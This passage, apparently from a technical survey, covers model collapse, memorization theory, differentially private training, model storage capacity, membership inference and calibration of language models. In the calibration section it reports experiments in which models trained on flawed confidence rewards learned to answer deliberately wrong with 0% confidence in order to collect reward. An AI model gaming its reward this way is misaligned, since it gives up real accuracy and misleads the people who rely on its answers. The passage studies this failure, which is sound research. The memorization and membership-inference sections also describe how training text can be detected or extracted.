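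Theorists have proved the same pattern for linear regression. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) shows that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when each generation trains only on new synthetic data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error stays below a fairly small constant when new data are added to the earlier data, and they observed the same difference in small language models trained on TinyStories. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this bound to a wide range of statistical models. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, in regression, the error diverges with probability one, not just on average, when new data replace the old.

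A bounded error can still be a problem. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) studies a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. If the synthetic data are of low quality, the error levels off at a value proportional to the square of the synthetic share, however much data one adds. This result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both hold for the same model, because the two papers use "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit over the generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for error that no longer falls at the rate the scaling law predicts.

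The prediction that the error grows without limit therefore depends mainly on the assumption that each generation discards the original data. Developers have no reason to discard the human text they have already collected, and they select and check synthetic text rather than sampling it blindly. For its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had a language model rephrase human-written passages. According to its 2025 technical report, training once on each of ten rephrased versions led to about 29% accuracy on a test of factual questions, compared with about 24% after ten passes over the originals. The rephrasing model started from human text each time, so its errors could not build up from one generation to the next as they do in the Gaussian example.

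The prediction of runaway collapse held in small experiments that met its premise, but that premise doesn't describe how developers build large models. The plateau in *Strong Model Collapse* is more relevant to developers because it can occur even if they keep all their original data. To predict where the plateau would lie for a real model, they would need to know how much of their web text came from other models and how good that text was, but web pages rarely have labels with this information.

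## Memorization

Many facts appear only once or twice in human text. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that when such rare cases make up enough of the data, a learner must memorize them to reach the best possible accuracy. Under classical theory, a learner has no reason to do this, because fitting rare cases would lower the training loss without improving predictions elsewhere. Other researchers have since measured how many bits a language model can store and used the result to predict when an outsider can tell whether a text was in the training data.

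### Four meanings of the word

Feldman defined label memorization for models that assign a label to each input. A training example's memorization score is the probability that the trained model labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained on the same data without that example does. If a network labels a picture correctly 95% of the time after training with it and 15% of the time after training without it, the score is 0.8.

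*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to text. Its score compares the share of a document's tokens that models predict correctly when trained with the document and when trained without it. Experimenters can test for verbatim reproduction with only one model, by giving it the opening of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage word for word.

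*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a fourth definition, based on compression. If a model assigns a text probability p, the text can be stored in about −log₂ p bits using that model. Unintended memorization is how many fewer bits the text takes with the trained model than with a reference model that captures only the general patterns of the language. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it.

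If 1,000 web pages carry the same software license, a model trained on them will probably recite it, which counts as verbatim reproduction. The counterfactual score for any one of those pages is still close to zero, because removing that page leaves 999 copies. A page can also have a high counterfactual score even though the model is unlikely to reproduce it verbatim. If training on a page raises the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly from 30% to 70%, the score is 0.4, but the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right is about 1 in 56 million if errors are independent.

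Different definitions of memorization can rank the same texts in opposite orders. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language and tracked three strings that appeared with different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most common string was memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The order reversed under two other measures, which use a model that had not trained on the string as a baseline. Common strings share more of their structure with the rest of the data, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen them.

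### Feldman's theorem

The theorem concerns inputs of N types, each with one correct label. The learner receives n independent examples. It may be given the possible frequencies, but not which type has which frequency, and the labels carry no information about this. Feldman averages the learner's error over many such problems and compares it with the error of the best possible learner, which may itself be high.

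A type that appears exactly once in the sample is a singleton. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type, the expected frequency of a singleton is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that a type with frequency α appears exactly once, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the types that did. The theorem then states that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong).

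The proof adds up the accuracy lost to mistakes. A wrong answer for one type lowers accuracy by that type's frequency, and τ₁ is the best estimate of that frequency for every singleton. If a singleton's label cannot be inferred from the other examples, the learner can reliably get it right only by memorizing it.

For example, suppose a learner has to answer yes or no and receives 1,000 examples. Half of all cases belong to 500 uncommon types, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half belong to 500,000 very rare types, each with a frequency of one in a million. On average, about 184 uncommon types and about 500 very rare types appear exactly once in the sample. Those uncommon types account for 18.4% of future cases, and the very rare ones for only 0.05%. Memorizing the very rare types is nearly useless, but the learner can't tell them apart from the uncommon types it has also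 seen only once. If it guesses on all of them instead of memorizing, it loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy.

How much accuracy a model loses by not memorizing depends on the types with frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If a million types each had a frequency of one in a million, almost every example in a training set of 1,000 would be a singleton, but memorizing them all would raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

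Feldman calculated how much mistakes on singletons would raise a model's error for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 types and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. Getting them all wrong would therefore add about 8 percentage points, or about 7 if the model guesses among ten labels.

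The same reasoning can justify memorizing wrong labels, as long as a label seen once is more likely to be right than any other. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that existing frameworks conflate rare but valid examples with errors. Feldman's model treats the two alike because a learner that has seen only one example can't tell which kind it is. The objection matters more when developers have other information, such as how reliable the example's source website is.

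Real inputs rarely repeat exactly, so Feldman also treats each type as a subpopulation of similar inputs. This version further assumes that learning the label of one member changes the model's predictions for the others.

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result. For some tasks, if many subpopulations appear only once in the training data, any learner with nearly optimal accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the bits in that data, including bits irrelevant to the task. In one such task, members of a subpopulation share the values of some bits, and their other bits are random. After one example, a learner can't tell which bits are shared, so it has to keep nearly all of them to recognize the next member. A second example would differ from the first in about half of the random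 bits, and after ten examples only about 1 in 512 of the random bits would still look shared. Another of their tasks, predicting the next symbol, is a simplified version of language modeling. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language.

### Tests on pictures and text

Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran the first direct test in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, training 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They gave each photograph a memorization score, which is the fraction of networks that labeled it correctly after training on it minus the fraction that did so without training on it. About 32% of the photographs scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these from the training data lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with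 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

That difference is modest, and better evidence comes from 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training photograph strongly affected accuracy on one test photograph. The pairs involved 2.9% of the test set, and 89% of those test photographs depended strongly on just one training photograph. The theory predicts such pairs, and the search could have found very few. But Feldman and Zhang acknowledge that they couldn't verify the theory directly. Nobody knows how common each subpopulation in ImageNet is, so nobody can calculate τ₁ and compare it with the measured loss of accuracy.

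Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found a similar pattern when the small language model DistilBERT classified text. On three tasks, removing the most memorized examples from the training data reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The memorized examples were also unusual. The 10% of negative film reviews with the highest memorization scores contained 36% positive phrases on average, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. Zheng and Jiang estimated these scores with a mathematical approximation instead of retraining the model without each example.

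Zhang and colleagues studied next-token prediction itself. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Some texts in unusual formats had memorization scores above 0.5, and a news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Articles on stock options that followed a common template scored 0.04. The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the models that trained on them did not learn them.

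Those models made 60 passes through their data, far more than developers usually make in pretraining. Feldman showed that the average memorization score equals the generalization gap in accuracy, which was 16 to 17 percentage points in these experiments. In ordinary pretraining the gap is close to zero, so the average score must be too, although individual documents can still have high scores.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models on artificial languages and concluded that a model cannot learn a language as well as possible without memorizing some of its training strings. Their evidence shows that memorization accompanies good performance, but not that memorization causes it. When they temporarily left out strings the model had already learned, memorization fell and performance on new strings improved, so at least some of the memorization was unnecessary.

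Memorized examples may also help with inputs from outside their subpopulation. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved that a linear model can combine features that each appeared only once in training, even if they never appeared together. They found a similar effect in small image networks, but only when the network's design let it process the parts of an input separately.

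### From labels to next tokens

Feldman's theorem assumes that each input has one correct label, but most passages can continue in many ways. A model that gave a probability of nearly one to the token it saw in training would have a very high loss whenever a different token followed.

The assumption is more reasonable when a text states a fact. Suppose a sentence gives the month a particular person was born. A model that hasn't memorized the month can do little better than spread its probability over twelve possibilities, for a loss of about 2.5 nats, while one that has can bring the loss close to zero. The proof still works in this case because it only adds up losses weighted by frequency. Each forgotten singleton adds about 2.5 × τ₁ nats to the total.

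The theorem's premise about subpopulations also requires that memorizing a sentence help with other sentences about the same fact. The premise fails if a model can recite a biography but cannot use it to answer a question. Few tokens state rare facts, so forgetting those facts might hardly change the average log loss.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data, cannot test the theorem. It leaves one copy of everything, so the singletons remain and the theorem predicts no harm. Deduplication should, however, reduce verbatim reproduction. According to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, near-duplicates account for a large majority of the text that models memorize. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that models can also piece together a passage from partly overlapping versions, so removing only exact copies may not be enough.

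### The cost of private training

Differential privacy provides a better test because it limits how much a model can learn from any single example. The standard training method caps each example's contribution to every parameter update and adds random noise. This guarantees that including one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

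Google trained a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so training on one sequence can multiply the probability of an output by at most about 7.4. If the model would otherwise produce a certain phone number with a probability of one in a million, training on one sequence that contains it can raise this to at most about 7.4 in a million. If three sequences contain the number, the limit rises to about 400 in a million. A private model can therefore still learn facts that recur often.

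Google tested models for memorization by giving them 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing the next 50 tokens they generated with the original text. It detected no exact or approximate memorization in VaultGemma, but found some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. On SIQA, a multiple-choice test of social common sense, the scores were 46.2% and 49.3%. A larger loss on facts fits the theorem, but the two models had different training data, and guessing keeps scores on multiple-choice tests from falling very low. The noise may also slow the learning of common facts, and the overall TriviaQA score doesn't separate common facts from rare ones.

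In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had more control over what their models were trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were newer than its pretraining data. They then had each model write articles on these topics and used another language model to check their claims against Wikipedia.

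| Training | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning, although the difference between ordinary training and private training at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for the AI articles. The most relevant experiment varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only after several repetitions, and under stricter privacy it did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. On the science topics, the private model often had a lower average loss than the ordinary one, even though its articles were less accurate.

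Feldman developed the theorem partly to explain why private image classifiers were less accurate, so their lower accuracy was not a new test of the theorem. The language-model results came later and could have contradicted it. In these experiments, the effect for facts was in the predicted direction, but the predicted size cannot be tested without the frequencies needed to calculate τ₁.

### How many bits a model can store

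Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on data with no patterns to learn. They drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each 64-token string carried 704. As they added strings, the total bits memorized rose and then leveled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings.

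Models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text. Loss on new text rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell once the data exceeded it. This is the double descent described earlier, with data and capacity both measured in bits. The researchers suggest that a model that can't store every example separately has to rely on patterns that examples share.

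A model with enough capacity to memorize its training data may still generalize first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some models had far more capacity than they needed to store the training answers, yet they generalized immediately. According to their fitted curve, a model needs about 37 passes through the data to memorize random answers that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorize answers that fill half. The results suggest that a model memorizes first only if memorizing is faster than learning the general rule.

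Song and Ye also measured a much lower capacity. The table includes a third estimate, from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in 2024, which Morris and colleagues cite.

| Researchers | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Knowledge | about 2 |
| Song and Ye | One random answer to each four-token question | about 0.8 |

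The figures are compatible because each describes what training achieved on a particular task, and better training might store more. Morris and colleagues also counted the information in every token of their strings, whereas Song and Ye counted only the information in the answer, which is about 7 bits when there are 115 possibilities. Song and Ye's models needed parameters to tell the questions apart too, but this wasn't counted as stored information. Knowledge may take more room than a random string because a model has to retrieve it in response to a question, not just continue a sequence. The networks and training procedures also differed, so the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

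Models trained on ordinary text may contain much less information than these limits allow. Qiu and colleagues' compression method needed only about 1 bit per parameter.

### Recognizing training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest attack classifies a text as training data if its loss is below a cutoff. Morris and colleagues scored this attack on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect identification gets 1. They fitted an S-shaped curve in which the score falls as the training set grows relative to the model's capacity. They used the curve to choose three training-set sizes for each of two GPT-2 models, then trained the models and checked the predictions.

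| Predicted score | Measured, 124 million parameters | Measured, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
| 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

The predictions were accurate at both ends of the curve but missed by up to 0.09 in the middle, where it is steepest. They were quantitative and were made before the measurements, but they rest on a fitted curve, not a theorem. Replacing 3.6 bits per parameter with 0.8 would make no difference, because refitting the curve would compensate.

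For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, the curve predicts a score of 0.5, so the attack should do no better than guessing on an average text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits, or about two bits per 1,000 training tokens.

Two bits could still be useful evidence. If an attacker knew exactly how well the model would predict a document without having trained on it, a saving of two bits would favor membership by four to one. The cutoff attack misses such a small saving because some documents are much harder to predict than others. A stronger attack could estimate each document's difficulty from models that had not trained on it, as Zhang and colleagues did to measure counterfactual memorization. The fitted curve doesn't cover such attacks, which require much more computation.

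A model with this average can also memorize some passages completely. If a 1,000-token passage takes 3,000 bits, 29 billion bits are enough for almost 10 million passages, or only 0.06% of the training text. In tests, Google found memorized passages in every non-private version of Gemma. One of these, Gemma 2 27B, was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or about 480 per parameter, so the curve predicts that the cutoff attack would fail on its average training text.

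Morris and colleagues got a different result with carefully deduplicated data. Given enough of it, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so generalization could explain every successful completion. Repetition probably accounts for much of the difference from Gemma, because the training mixture that VaultGemma shares with Gemma 2 could include the same document up to seven times, in addition to any copies on other websites. An attack that fails on randomly chosen documents may therefore still succeed on one that many websites have copied.

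## Calibration

A model that has not memorized a fact can still be useful if its probabilities show how uncertain the answer is. In the earlier example of a person's birth month, a model that gives each month a probability of one in twelve will be right about one time in twelve, so its probabilities are calibrated. Theorists have argued that minimizing log loss should produce calibration even though nobody trains for it directly. The argument also matters for hallucination, because the main theorem in the next section assumes calibration.

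### Three kinds of confidence

A model that assigns probabilities to statements is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability v it assigns, a fraction v of the statements given that probability are true. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups of similar confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. For example, a model that gets 48 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 24 of 40 right at 60% confidence has an error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

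A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Calibration also depends on the source of the questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly miscalibrated on law.

A language model's "confidence" can refer to three quantities. One is the probability the model gives to a single token, which is the subject of next-token calibration. This is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter, but not for an open question, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

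Calibration over meanings is measured by sampling a model's answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 50 times. It writes "Canberra" 20 times, "It's Canberra" 9 times and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 6 times, and it names Sydney 11 times and Melbourne 4 times. Canberra is the most common answer, with 35 of the 50 samples, so the model's confidence in it is 70%, even though no single wording accounts for more than 40%. The model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%. With 50 samples, the confidence estimate for one question has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but these errors largely average out over thousands of questions.

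Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes, such as "I'm 90% sure". Log loss trains a base model to write this phrase about as often as people do in a similar context, whether or not the model's own answers are right 90% of the time. A model can therefore be well calibrated in the other two ways and still state its confidence unreliably.

### Why low log loss should bring calibration

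Log loss is a proper loss, meaning that its average is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities. A model that did so would be calibrated, but no real model does. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) asked what condition a model far from the true probabilities must meet to be calibrated.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a set of statements, of which only 60% are true. Its average log loss on them is 0.696 nats. Replacing every 70% with 60% lowers the loss to 0.673. This correction depends only on the probability the model gave, not on the content of each statement. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind can lower its loss.

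Błasiok and colleagues proved a version for approximate calibration that allows only smooth corrections. For squared loss, the square of the smoothed calibration error is at most the most that a smooth correction could reduce the loss. For example, if no smooth correction reduces the loss by more than 0.0001, the smoothed calibration error is at most 0.01.

A model trained for low loss can still be miscalibrated if it cannot represent the correction its probabilities need. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. The answer is "no" for all x below −1 and "yes" for all x above 1, and in between both are equally likely. The best-fitting curve gives "yes" a probability of about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true figure is 50%. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot produce that shape. A deep network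 can represent such corrections with a few more layers, so one trained until no easy improvement remains should be close to calibrated.

Image classifiers seemed to contradict this. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated, even though they were trained with log loss. Błasiok and colleagues reply that those networks had minimized the loss on their training pictures, but a network is calibrated on new pictures only if no simple correction to its predictions would lower its loss on them. A network that labels every training picture correctly can keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence toward 100%, even while its loss on new pictures rises. Developers often kept training anyway, because they cared about the share of correct labels.

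This reply came after the fact, but it has independent support. If the equivalence holds, a simple correction must exist, and Guo and colleagues found one by rescaling the outputs with a single number chosen on held-out data. The reply also implies that language models should be better calibrated than those classifiers, because a language model's loss on new text stays close to its training loss.

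### From tokens to meanings

Pretraining adjusts the probabilities of tokens, so the argument may not extend to the meanings of whole answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proposed extending it in three steps and proved one of them.

The proved step is again an equivalence, and it holds for any rule that sorts answers into classes, such as answers with the same meaning. A correction multiplies the probability of every answer in the model's most probable class by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence in that class, then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. A factor of about 0.64, for example, lowers a confidence of 70% to 60%. The model's confidence in its most probable class is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such correction lowers the model's log loss on the same source of questions.

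Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that pretraining removes any inefficiency the model could easily learn to correct. They cite a 2024 theorem that supports a weaker claim about networks with the lowest possible loss for their size. In real training, such corrections reduce the loss only slightly. In the earlier example, changing 70% to 60% saves 0.023 nats per question. If one token in 10,000 begins an answer of this kind, the average loss falls by about two millionths of a nat. Whether training achieves reductions this small is an empirical question.

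The remaining step concerns which corrections are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make a Canberra answer less likely, it must adjust the first token, before it has written anything that identifies the answer. To do this, it needs to estimate how likely it is to end up with Canberra. The researchers proved that if a model can compute this probability at every point in its answer, a small additional circuit can make the correction. They did not prove that training would find that circuit.

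If all three steps hold, a base model should be calibrated over meanings whenever it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't have to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues drew three predictions from this:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Reinforcement learning and similar post-training can break calibration, because they don't minimize log loss.
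- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps first, can break calibration because the model often can't predict its answer before it has worked through the problem.

### The tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics only, with reasoning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough.

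Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration did not improve with accuracy. On mathematics problems, small models that answered immediately were often wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly low.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the one further trained on human preferences with direct preference optimization was markedly miscalibrated. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example conversations with log loss were better calibrated.

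Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts at every problem and gives various wrong answers in the other 20, its most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

### How much the results support the theory

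Some of this was already known, as Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had reported that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback made them look miscalibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also documented worse calibration after post-training, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026).

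The prediction about base models still went beyond the earlier findings. Kadavath and colleagues had written that they would not expect calibration unless the model could see the answer options, since an answer such as "Washington" can be paraphrased in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping answers by meaning, and they found calibration on open questions. They also found that larger models were no better calibrated, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found an improvement with size on multiple choice. A few hundred badly calibrated results from base models would have counted against the theory.

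The predictions about post-training and reasoning were much less likely to be proved wrong. They state only that calibration *can* break, and Nakkiran and colleagues add that the theory doesn't rule out a calibrated post-trained model, so either result would have been consistent with it. The theory also covers only questions similar to the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, so a failure there would not count against the theory.

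A riskier test used the condition that a model must be able to predict its own answers. The researchers took five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three answer styles on GSM8K. For each of the 15 combinations, they sampled 50 answers per question and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to imitate the model's final answers, including the wrong ones, straight from the question. The adapter's log loss on held-out questions, minus the entropy of the model's answers, measures how far it fell short of perfect imitation. The theory predicts a large shortfall where calibration is poor. Measuring the shortfall doesn't require the correct answers, so the prediction could have proved false, with large shortfalls in models other than the poorly calibrated ones.

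The two measures rose together, as predicted. But most of the combinations with a large shortfall involved reasoning, so much of the correlation reflects the difference between reasoning and direct answers. The smallest model answering in sentences is more informative because it was a base model answering directly. The first prediction implied that it should be calibrated, yet its calibration error was high. Its adapter also did badly, as the theory predicts. This is only one case on one dataset, and testing many base models that answer directly would show much more clearly whether predictability explains calibration.

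The prediction therefore held only for base models giving direct answers to familiar kinds of questions. Two of the three steps in the argument for it are still conjectures.

### What post-training changes

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's. It tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The table shows calibration errors based on the probabilities of the answer letters.

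| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training caused most of the decline in calibration, although it raised every model's accuracy. The chat format made calibration slightly worse still, which the researchers traced partly to who appeared to have given the answer. When they presented an answer as the assistant's own, the models' confidence in it averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher than when the same answer came from the user, depending on how they measured confidence.

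In a separate test, the models had to give a percentage for how likely each of the four options was to be correct, one option at a time. Calibration errors were 0.17 to 0.52 for base models and 0.41 to 0.71 for post-trained models in the chat format. Only one of the four options is correct, so a model that gives 90% every time has an error of 0.65. Even before post-training, stated confidence was much worse calibrated than the probabilities of the answer letters.

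It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. The Mistral comparison suggests that fine-tuning with log loss does little harm to calibration. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language tested. That tuning was apparently supervised, because the problem shrank with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct token from 100% to slightly less. This result is compatible with the theory, which predicts calibration only on the kind of data used in training, because instruction data differ from test questions. The prediction's wording has also changed. The 2025 preprint's abstract attributed miscalibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, while the abstract that Nakkiran and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 refers to instruction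 tuning in general.

The damage may be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature made their post-trained models fairly well calibrated on several tests. Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities. At a temperature of 2, for example, a 90–10 split becomes 75–25. Post-training had therefore left miscalibration that a simple adjustment could correct, which is the kind that training on log loss should remove, according to Błasiok and colleagues' argument. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the problem persists because developers generally don't measure calibration, and partly blames benchmarks that reward guessing, which a later section discusses.

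### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train stated confidence directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

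p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

For any p, this is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs.

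| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The penalty produced good calibration on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, so the penalty did not restore calibration that the model had before. The ordinary reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence would have an error of 0.37. On unfamiliar tests, the penalty reduced the error, but the error remained large. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to questions from a different source.

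Similar rewards can encourage deliberate mistakes. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward for a calibrated answer is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model would then get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards have this flaw and trained small models on rewards with and without it. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. DeepMath and BigMath are collections of mathematics problems.

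| Reward | Deliberate errors pay if p is below | HotpotQA version, easy | HotpotQA version, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 63% | 21% | 53% | 32% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | never | 63% | 20% | 51% | 31% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 50% | 53% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Correctness and log penalty | 65% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 27% |
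| Brier penalty only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The flawed rewards caused the predicted behavior, with models giving answers such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence. On the HotpotQA version, the relative loss of accuracy was greatest on hard questions, as the formula implies. But the double penalty had almost no effect on BigMath. The theory identifies what a model could gain by answering wrongly, but it doesn't predict whether the model will learn to do so during training. Accuracy can also fall without the flaw. One reward that never favors wrong answers reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

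Tan and colleagues also ranked the sound rewards by whether they penalize overconfidence more or less than underconfidence. The trained models' errors mostly followed this ranking, and the correctness-only reward led to the most overconfidence. The experiments could have contradicted these specific predictions, so the results are good evidence for the theory of scoring rules, though only for models of up to about 4 billion parameters.

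### Stated confidence in recent assistants

The calibration of commercial assistants varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, and each model gave an answer and its confidence in it as a percentage. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an average Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, at 0.367.

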